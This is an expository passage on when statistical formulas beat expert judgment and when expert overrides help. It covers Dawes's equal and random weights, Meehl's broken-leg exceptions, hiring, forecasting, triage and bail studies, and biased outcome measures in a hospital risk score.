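If models of judges work because they capture an expert's policy and apply it consistently, the expert's weights ought to be better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, checked this with random weights. They decided in advance only whether each fact should count for or against, then let chance determine how much, and repeated this 10,000 times for each task. (They first put all the facts on a common scale, since adding a grade average of 3.5 to a test score of 650 more or less ignores the grades.) Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, had already announced that such models were superior to real judges. Dawes later gave these average correlations:

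| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted formula, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

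Random weights did about as well as the weights copied from judges, and in the last three academic comparisons they did at least slightly better. So the models succeeded because the judges knew whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction and the models added up the facts consistently, not because the judges had a fine sense of how much each fact should count.

The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to agree. If two facts are unrelated, counting the first double and counting the second double still gives scores that correlate at 0.8. Adding is powerful in itself. If *k* facts each correlate at *r* with the outcome and at *s* with one another, their sum correlates with the outcome at

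*kr* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*s*).

The sum of three unrelated facts that each correlate 0.3 with the outcome correlates 0.52 with it. If the facts correlate 0.5 with one another, the sum's correlation with the outcome is only 0.37, because they partly repeat the same information.

Simple addition worked even for the ellipses, although the experimenters had used a different rule to set their values. They had multiplied each ellipse's size, shape and greyness in pairs and added the products. People who practised with the right answer shown after every trial scored 0.84, while a plain sum of the three features scored 0.97.

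Estimating weights is worthwhile when there are enough cases, and Dawes suggests 15 or 20 per input. The Illinois study had nine per input, and equal weights beat the fitted formula. The MMPI data had 78 per input, and the fitted formula was much more accurate. Choosing the inputs matters too, and Dawes and Corrigan's advice was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". Equal weights on all 11 MMPI scores gave 0.34, while Goldberg's sum of five gave 0.44.

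Equal weights can also help when there is no outcome to predict. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping people, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each aim. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each aim should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet with the highest score stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city council adopted it. Equal weights couldn't be checked against a later outcome, but they let everyone see how the bullet had been chosen.

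### AI trained on human judgments

An AI system trained to reproduce experts' decisions resembles Goldberg's models. It can learn from experts without recorded outcomes, and it can become more accurate than they are by being more consistent. But it cannot detect errors that all the experts share. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will also give that information the wrong weight.

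In his own data, copying raised the typical psychologist from 0.28 to 0.31, while the best weights would have reached 0.46. Averaging all 29 psychologists raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72, so they probably shared most of the error in their weights. Fitting the weights to actual diagnoses corrected this shared error, which adding more psychologists would not have done.

The difference was starker in a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes describes. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then untreatable, and coded features of each before rating its overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that imitated the doctors' ratings did no better, and Kaufmann and Wittmann list its gain as −0.01. But a formula fitted to survival times did predict survival modestly from the features the doctors had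 coded, which suggests that they had identified useful features but combined them poorly.

A language model is not restricted to weighted sums, so it might also copy some of the insight that C measures, but it can copy experts' biases in more detail too.

Training the model only on the best experts would obviously improve it, if one could identify them. Goldberg looked for a way to identify them without using outcomes and did not find one. The more consistent psychologists were no more accurate than the others. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group, while models of the dissenters did either much better or much worse. One could tell which only by checking the models' predictions against the patients' diagnoses.

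## What experts' exceptions add in hiring, sales planning and emergency triage

Experts can add something to a formula only when they *override* it, meaning that they decide to depart from what it recommends. The best-known argument for letting them do so is Meehl's own. In his example, a table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, while the table still gives 90%. A *broken-leg exception* is a rare, decisive fact of this kind.

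Meehl wanted such exceptions scored too, like any other claim that a case is different. Recht quotes Meehl as saying that if a clinician does worse than the table on those cases, "we would be well advised to ignore him".

### How often an override has to be right

For yes-or-no predictions, an override turns a yes into a no or the reverse, so the expert is right exactly when the formula would have been wrong. Let *h* be the share of the overridden cases on which the formula would have been right. Over *n* overrides, the expert's net gain in correct predictions is

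*n*(1 − *h*) − *nh* = *n*(1 − 2*h*).

Overriding the formula produces a net gain only if *h*, the share of overridden cases the formula would have gotten right, is less than half. Suppose an expert overrides the formula 100 times. If the formula would have been right in 40 of those cases, the expert is right in the other 60, a net gain of 20 correct predictions. If the formula would have been right in 70, the expert is right in only 30, a net loss of 40.

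A formula that is right 90% of the time may still be usually wrong about people with broken legs, but its overall accuracy determines how strong a clue must be to justify overriding it. If the formula is right with probability *a* before anybody sees the clue, Bayes' rule implies that the clue must be more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as common when the formula is wrong as when it is right. For the professor, the clue must be more than nine times as common on the Fridays when he stays at home as on those when he goes to the cinema. A broken leg easily meets that threshold. A yawn at lunch might be twice as common on the Fridays when he stays at home, but that only lowers the chance of a cinema visit from 90% to about 82%, so the best prediction is still that he will go.

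All this assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. In an emergency department, sending home someone who is bleeding dangerously is much worse than admitting someone who is fine. If the first mistake is nine times as bad, a doctor should overrule a formula's advice to send the patient home whenever the chance of danger is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Most of those overrides will prove unnecessary, but the doctor will still be right to make them. One can score such exceptions too, if the score weights each mistake by how bad it is.

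### Experts who know the job

Recruiters ought to be good at finding useful exceptions, because they meet the candidates and know the work. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas had predicted how employees or students would do. The experts were familiar with the jobs and organisations, and many of them had more information than the formula. These are the average correlations with each outcome:

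| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Before any corrections, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings correlated at 0.74 and the formula at 0.54. The collection includes Sarbin's counsellors and the Oregon admissions committee, so not all of the evidence is new. With the strictest correction for weights that fit their own sample too well, the formula's lead disappears on two of the five outcomes, though the experts don't lead on either.

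Kuncel and colleagues wrote that nobody had documented a case supporting the objection that an expert can adapt to a changing job while an equation can't. They added that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless some weight changes sign. If a job did change that much, they would have an expert revise the weights and then keep using the equation.

But this comparison covers every judgment, and an expert who is less accurate than the formula overall could still be right in the few cases where they would overrule it. Testing this requires experts who have seen the formula's answer and are free to ignore it.

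### Managers who overrule a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied hiring managers at 15 firms that employ low-skilled service workers for jobs similar to data entry or answering calls. The firms had started using an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. The main outcome was job tenure, or how long a new employee stayed. Tenure matters to these firms because they spend weeks training people, and half of those who left had gone within 99 days.

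Locations had introduced the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could estimate that it lengthened tenure by about 25%. They then examined how managers used it, with data on 91,000 hires and 445 managers. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. Some managers had few green applicants to choose from, so the researchers divided each count by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies. The average exception rate was 22%.

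Hires left sooner when their managers overruled the test more often, even in comparisons between managers at the same location. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have made better hires. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. Some individual exceptions may well have been good, as 30 out of 100 were in the example above.

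The study has some weaknesses. The firms recorded hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. Managers also weren't randomly assigned to make many or few exceptions, and a manager might make more in a month when the green applicants happened to be poor. Hoffman and colleagues tried several analyses to limit these problems. They also checked whether managers were giving up tenure to get faster workers, and found no sign of that in output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of the hires.

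### What interviews add

Managers' private impressions come largely from CVs and interviews. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Dana, Dawes and Peterson had participants predict the grades of two fellow students from background information that included earlier grades. The participants also interviewed one of the two students however they liked, and the interviews made their predictions worse. In one version of the experiment, the interviewee secretly used a random system to choose answers, and the interviewers were just as confident in their impressions as those who had heard real answers. In a later part of the study, people said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview.

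Dana and his co-authors give two explanations. People can make a coherent story out of almost anything a candidate says, and because of that story they give less weight to better evidence. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) calls the second effect dilution and argues that it can make a holistic judgment less accurate than one based on the grades or test scores alone.

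Meijer and colleagues suggest that interviewers can still use their impressions, for example by turning them into a number and adding it to the other scores. Suppose a candidate scores 4 on an ability test, 5 for conscientiousness, 3 for background and 3 in a structured interview, where every candidate gets the same questions. An interviewer who is moderately impressed adds another 3, making 18. They say this gives interviewers more sense of control and generally makes decisions neither better nor worse, unless the impression gets a high weight. They expect lower accuracy if the interviewer can change the total afterwards.

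If people are better at collecting facts than at combining them, a person should conduct the interview and a formula should make the prediction. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment that nearly reversed these roles at a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Human recruiters interviewed some applicants, an AI voice agent built on a language model interviewed others, and the rest could choose between the two. The agent followed the same guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's test results and made the decision.

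The main comparison covered 53,660 applications, by the count in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. The company made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be employed for at least a month. The company's recruiters had not expected this. About 60% of them had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

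AI interviews raised starts by 18% and month-long jobs by 17%, so people who started work were about equally likely to last a month in both groups. That is still a good result, because a company making more offers from the same pool would normally expect to hire weaker people. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive, although *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes the evidence on productivity as narrower.

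They attribute the gains to consistency. The AI's interviews varied less than the recruiters' did, while still responding to what each applicant said. The difference in coverage was small, with 42% of AI interviews and 39% of human ones counting as comprehensive. The system also had technical trouble in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Jabarian himself thinks the technology currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best. (He took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.)

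The experiment weakens one argument for experts, that only a person can get a stranger to reveal the facts needed to make a good exception. At least for call-centre jobs, software that asks questions consistently can do this about as well. People made all the hiring decisions, so the experiment did not test whether an AI would make better ones.

### Adjusting sales forecasts

Planners at companies that make or sell goods have a better record than the hiring managers. Their software produces a statistical forecast of demand for each product, and they adjust it when they expect unusual circumstances, such as a promotion. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies. In three of the four, the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average.

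Larger adjustments produced most of the benefit, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, and the planners more often moved the forecast in the wrong direction when they raised it. Fildes and his co-authors saw this as a sign of optimism.

The break-even rule is a little different for quantities. Suppose the software predicts sales of 1,000 and the company sells 800. Any adjusted forecast between 600 and 1,000 is more accurate than the original. In general, an adjustment helps if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the software's error. A small adjustment is rarely too large unless the forecast was already almost perfect, so when it does harm, it has usually gone in the wrong direction. If small adjustments often do harm, the planners making them probably have little idea whether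 sales will be higher or lower than the forecast.

A planner who changes a forecast by half is more likely to have heard about something specific, such as a big customer leaving. That is much closer to a broken-leg case than a feeling that 1,000 looks a bit high. Planners may also need a firmer reason to cut a forecast than to raise one, since people in a company generally want to hear that sales will be good. By banning small adjustments, a company could probably keep most of the benefit of adjusting forecasts and save its planners a good deal of time.

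### A test for hidden information

In hiring and sales planning, researchers inferred what experts knew from whether their exceptions helped. But an expert can notice something real and still do worse than the formula, as the parole officer did when he exaggerated a true difference. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test that separates whether experts know something from whether their exceptions help. They applied it to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut in the emergency departments of three hospitals, where doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home.

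The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points system, can help with this decision. It uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests and whether the patient has liver disease. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Alur and colleagues counted patients as having needed admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met this definition.

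| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors made the fewest correct decisions in the table, but mainly because they were cautious. A hospital using the cutoff with the most correct decisions would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed to stay, an error rate no hospital would accept.

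To test whether the doctors were using anything besides the nine facts, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine. No formula based only on those facts can tell the two patients in a pair apart. The researchers randomly swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the number of errors with that in the real decisions. If the doctors were using only the nine facts, their real decisions should have been no better than the shuffled ones.

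Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair of patients changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of them needed admission. This was true of 44 of the 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on the nine inputs. In 42 of the 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it. Chance would almost never produce such a lopsided result, so the doctors seem to have known something that was not among the nine inputs.

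The same counts also give a rough estimate of how much this knowledge improved accuracy. Shuffling the decisions would have led to about 44 errors on average in those 44 pairs, whereas the doctors made 4. The difference is 40 errors among 2,000 patients, or 2 percentage points of accuracy. Replacing the doctors' decisions with a cutoff of "above 1" would add about 5 points, though it would miss more cases. The estimate of 2 points may be low, because doctors who admit 86% of patients rarely give two similar patients different answers. A more detailed opinion than "admit" or "send home" might have contained more information.

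The way the outcome is measured may also make the doctors look more accurate than they are. Admitted patients are more likely to receive urgent treatment, which then counts as proof that they needed admission, whereas similar patients at home might recover without it. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited, because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment and the data include patients who came back. But they acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that affect the outcome.

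### Using the expert's opinion as an input

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, went on to show how a formula can use what the doctors noticed. The method first sorts patients into groups that the available models cannot usefully divide any further. Within each group, it takes the patients the doctors admitted and the patients they sent home, and works out how often each kind had a bad outcome in the past. Those two rates become the forecasts for new patients. Within a group, this lowers the Brier score by

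Cov² / Var,

where Cov is the covariance between the doctors' decisions and the outcomes, and Var is the variance of the decisions. The variance of a yes-or-no decision is never more than a quarter, so the gain is at least four times the squared covariance.

On a better day, the same parole officer split 100 similar men into 50 good risks, of whom 5 reoffended, and 50 bad risks, of whom 25 did. The covariance is 0.10 and the variance 0.25, so the gain is 0.04, which lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. The officer only has to notice the extra fact, because the formula calculates how much it matters from the actual reoffending rates in his two groups. The gain is therefore the same even if he would have exaggerated the gap between the groups.

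The gain was small for the bleeding patients. Alur and colleagues divided them into seven groups, using simple decision trees as the competing models. The doctors' decisions were still related to outcomes within the groups. But on 724 patients set aside for testing, the Brier score was 0.136 with the doctors' decisions and 0.144 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Consulting the doctors selectively worked better. One policy left the decision to the doctor in only one of the seven groups and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77.0% for the doctors. But it caught only 97.4% of those who did need admission, while the doctors caught 99.7% and the guidelines call for at least 99%, so the policy isn't safe enough to use as it stands. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic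 Prediction*, found that human judgment could improve an algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients in an X-ray classification task.

### Exceptions when a machine can read the file

Alur's test compares doctors with nine-input formulas, but a hospital's records contain far more information. One example in the 2023 study is blood-thinning medication, which makes severe bleeding more likely but isn't an input to the Glasgow-Blatchford score. A doctor who asks about it may therefore seem to have special insight, even when the answer was already in a letter from the patient's GP. A model that reads clinical notes could use that letter too. Similarly, a model could read the email that told a sales planner about a promotion, or the CV in which a recruiter spotted something the job test didn't cover.

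Other facts are not in any file, but someone could learn them by asking. The patient may have seen doctors so rarely that no record mentions the blood thinners. The experiment in the Philippines suggests that a machine can do some of this asking, although a nervous applicant for a call-centre job is much easier to interview than a frightened, bleeding patient.

The exceptions that hold up are those based on facts nobody has recorded. A nurse may see that a patient has turned grey since the last blood test, or a manager may hear in the corridor that a customer is about to cancel. If the professor broke his leg on Friday afternoon, his friends will know before anyone enters it in a database. Recht points out that a clinician may be needed to observe a patient's behaviour or facial expression, but a formula can use the observation once she has written it down.

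Overriding a formula also becomes harder to justify as the formula gets more accurate. If the formula is right 70% of the time, a clue justifies an override when it is more than about 2.3 times as common among the formula's mistakes as among its successes. At 95%, the clue has to be more than 19 times as common. A nurse's general unease about a patient might meet the lower standard, but she would probably need to see something as definite as a broken leg to meet the higher one.

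## Bail, health-risk scores and outcomes that are measured badly

The outcome used to compare experts with a formula can make the comparison unfair in three ways. First, researchers may see outcomes only for the people an expert chose to release, hire or treat. When a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out what he would have done if released. Second, the recorded outcome may be a proxy for one that is harder to measure, as arrests are for crimes. Third, experts may have aims that the score leaves out. An admissions tutor who wants a varied class may do badly when scored on first-year grades, even if she admits the class she wanted.

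American bail hearings have given economists a good way to study these problems. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to keep the defendant in jail until trial or release him, sometimes on conditions or for a deposit. The law often limits the judge to predicting whether the defendant will return to court and, in many places, whether he will commit a crime before trial.

### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

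Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 80 and jails 20. Of the 80, 12 commit a crime before trial. An algorithm would also release 80, but it would jail 10 of the people the judge released and release 10 of those the judge jailed. Four of the 10 it would have jailed did commit crimes, so it would have prevented those crimes. It does better than the judge only if fewer than four of the 10 it would have released would have committed a crime, and nobody can observe that because the judge jailed them.

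If a share *r* of those ten would have committed a crime, the algorithm's total is 8 + 10*r*:

| Assumed rate among the ten | Crimes under the judge | Crimes under the algorithm | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 9 | Algorithm |
| 20% | 12 | 10 | Algorithm |
| 40% | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| 60% | 12 | 14 | Judge |
| 80% | 12 | 16 | Judge |

More data of the same kind won't show how the ten jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Their rate might be 10% if they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But it could be 60% if the judge jailed them because of something that is not in the records, such as a threat to a witness.

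The best-known attempt to get around this is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. According to *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), they used 758,027 cases from New York City and gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small flowcharts. The inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age.

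New York's judges differ a good deal in how many people they release, but the courts assign cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. They then had the algorithm select more of them for jail, riskiest first, until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. The records showed how everyone in this group had behaved after release, so the researchers did not have to guess.

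The stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. If they had followed the algorithm's ranking, they could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing about half as many extra people. Judges also released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

This is strong evidence about the extra people that strict judges jail, but weaker evidence about an algorithm working alone, because the lenient judges had already jailed the defendants who worried even them. The study's most quoted estimates are for replacing the judges completely, which could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. To get these figures, the team filled in missing outcomes using released defendants with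 similar records. This is the risky step in the example above, though the team also tried less favourable assumptions.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, highlights the study's finding that a model trained to copy the judges' decisions also reduced crime by more than the judges did. Similarly, Goldberg's models had diagnosed patients better than the psychologists they copied.

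### Judges who overrule the algorithm

New York's judges did not have this algorithm's advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges get an algorithm's recommendation and can ignore it. The algorithm is a points system similar to Burgess's, with inputs such as age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions. The study covers 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled the algorithm in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended jail.

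A judge who is stricter than the algorithm will often overrule it even when they agree about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. They counted missed court dates and new arrests among the people each would release.

To estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate, the researchers took all the defendants with risk scores below some cutoff. Some judges had released nearly all of these people and others fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if a court released everyone below the cutoff, as the algorithm would. They repeated this for other cutoffs to get an estimate for every release rate the judges used.

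"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" estimates that 90% of the bail judges in its sample did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random.

These results depend heavily on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Without it, researchers could only calculate bounds by assuming that either none or all of the jailed defendants would have got into trouble if released. The share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

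The finding about random choice is the less secure one. Of the defendants who were released, 15.9% got into trouble, while the extended line gives 14.7% for all defendants. Since the judges released 83%, the people they jailed would have had a rate of only about 9%, much lower than the rate for those they released. Drawing the line another way gives a rate nearer 2%. Judges may have jailed people who were this much less risky, but an error of one point in the 14.7% would change the 9% by about six points. The comparison with the algorithm is more secure, because at the lower risk scores there was usually a judge who had released everyone. When Angelova and colleagues extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

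The judges who did better are interesting because there is so little good evidence about the best experts. A judge's performance against the algorithm in the first half of the cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. This is the kind of retest that Melton's three best counsellors never had, and it suggests that the differences between judges were not just luck. (Against a more elaborate algorithm like Kleinberg's, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.)

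The better judges had no more experience than the others and overruled the algorithm about as often. Sex, race, politics and having a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a model for each group that predicted its decisions from the algorithm's inputs, and the two models performed almost identically. The better judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone or lived out of state, though neither fact is a strong sign of risk. After a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage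 points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

Part of the better judges' lead may come from the conditions they set rather than from prediction. They were 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions on the people they released and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment and supervision work, the people they released would commit less misconduct even if these judges were no better at telling who was risky. Setting effective conditions would still be a contribution, but a different one from spotting broken-leg cases.

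Experts also have little information in this setting. The judges usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which is held by video link and lasts less than five minutes. A doctor examining a patient has a much better chance of noticing something useful.

### Aims the score leaves out

New York law told bail judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so Kleinberg and colleagues use "crime" in their main results to mean missing court. Judges presumably also worry about robbery and assault, so they might have released harmless people who were likely to miss court and jailed dangerous people who would have appeared. The algorithm would then have beaten them at something they weren't trying to do, so the team also checked other outcomes and found that the algorithm's ranking could reduce violent crime too.

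Angelova and colleagues made similar checks. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, the share was never below 74% in any group. Judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who posed the same risk.

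The economist Ashesh Rambachan analyzed the New York decisions more cautiously. He allowed for judges who weigh the harm of a crime against the harm of needless jail differently, and looked for decisions that no such weighing could explain. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is much lower than 90%, but it is a minimum that allows for differences in judges' aims. *Man and machine* notes that in the New York data the effect of replacing every judge depends on the assumed policy preferences.

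This doubt is harder to remove in other decisions. Angelova and colleagues point out that bail judges have one permitted aim, while sentencing judges may pursue several. If a sentencing judge departs from a risk score, one cannot tell from rearrests alone whether the judge predicted badly or decided that a young mother deserved another chance. College admissions have the same problem, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on comparisons that use grades as the outcome.

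### Cost as a stand-in for need

A hospital algorithm shows what can go wrong when the recorded outcome replaces the one people care about. American health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complicated illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one of these tools at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

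The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were in the top 3%. For other patients in the top 45%, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them. Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the cutoff for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The algorithm had learned to predict patients' costs, and it did this well. But hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Healthcare Dive puts the gap at $1,801 a year. It doesn't show up in the raw averages because the Black patients in the sample were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active illnesses compared with 1.2 for White patients. Their average costs were therefore higher, at $8,442 compared with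 $7,540.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients chosen automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with the software's maker on a new version, which predicted a combination of future costs and flare-ups of chronic illness. According to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, the old version had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients, and the new one cut that number by 84%, to below 8,000. Doctors could correct the scores of patients below the automatic cutoff, but they undid only a small part of the bias, much less than changing the prediction target did.

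More information would not necessarily have helped. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a paper from 2024, argues that extra inputs can make a risk score worse, contrary to the common view. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a defendant's address helps an algorithm predict whether he will be arrested. But if arrests are a stand-in for crimes, adding the address can make the algorithm worse at predicting who will commit a crime, because it learns where the police patrol. A language model that reads the entire file has many more chances to make this kind of mistake.

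### False wins and hidden wins

Errors in the record do not always favour the machine. Suppose that the record is wrong in a random share *e* of cases, and that a predictor is really right in a share *a*. The predictor will appear to be right when it is right and the record is too, or when both are wrong:

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

The measured lead is therefore the real lead multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If a formula is right 80% of the time, an expert is right 70% of the time and the record is wrong in a fifth of cases, the formula will appear to be right 68% of the time and the expert 62%. Grove and colleagues would have called that a draw. Some of their 65 draws may be real wins hidden by a poor outcome measure, and since formulas won most of the clear results, they probably won most of the hidden ones too.

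Random errors in the recorded outcomes cannot make the worse predictor look better unless the record is wrong more than half the time. Errors at lower rates can make the worse predictor look better only if they are biased in one direction, as the hospital's costs were. In a contest to predict spending, the old algorithm would have looked excellent, and a doctor who identified sick patients with low bills would have scored worse for doing so.

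Biased errors in the outcome measure can also hide a machine's advantage over experts. If a program is scored against an expert's opinion, it is marked wrong for finding a tumour the expert cannot see. Missing outcomes similarly hide judges' mistakes. A murder by someone released on bail becomes widely known, but the statistics don't show which defendants were jailed needlessly.

Systematic errors in the recorded outcome probably help fitted formulas more often than they hurt them, because a formula is fitted to that record, whereas an expert usually tries to predict what the record stands for. This cannot explain all of the formulas' success. They also did well at predicting bankruptcy and how long patients with Hodgkin's disease lived, and those outcomes leave little room for dispute. A language model that was not fitted to the recorded outcome gets less of this help, so its win on a doubtful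 measure deserves slightly more trust than a fitted formula's.

### The objection to optimising predictions

Some critics think that better measurement would not be enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They read 387 reports, articles and web pages. According to *AI cannot predict the future*, a summary by two of them, they found 47 real uses and chose the eight with the most serious consequences. They concluded that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate" and that developers should have to show that a tool is not harmful before anyone uses it. In the version published in 2024, they argue instead that the systems fail on their own terms.

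The paper makes seven objections, several of them about accuracy. The target may not match what people care about, the training data rarely match the people the system is used on, and nobody can predict social outcomes very well. The paper also argues that a system can work worse for some groups, that people struggle to contest its decisions, and that they learn to game it. To show how these problems combine, it describes an imaginary state that gives teenagers driving licences according to their predicted risk of an accident. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their scores, and teenagers who pass drive more recklessly because a computer has told them they are safe.

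The remaining objection is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. In an earlier paper, Kleinberg and other colleagues argued that many policy problems are like deciding whether to take an umbrella, which only requires knowing if it will rain. Wang and colleagues say they have not found a single policy problem like that. In a bail case, for example, a judge who knows that a man will probably miss his court date still has to decide whether to jail him, send him a reminder or arrange a lift.

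The obvious reply is that human decisions should face the same test. A bail judge also makes a prediction about an individual, never learns what the people he jailed would have done, and may be influenced by the previous day's murder case. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan criticize it more strongly, writing that American criminal justice is inconsistent in its judgments and mistaken in its predictions. Mullainathan has documented the failings of both judges and algorithms through his work on the New York bail study and the hospital study.

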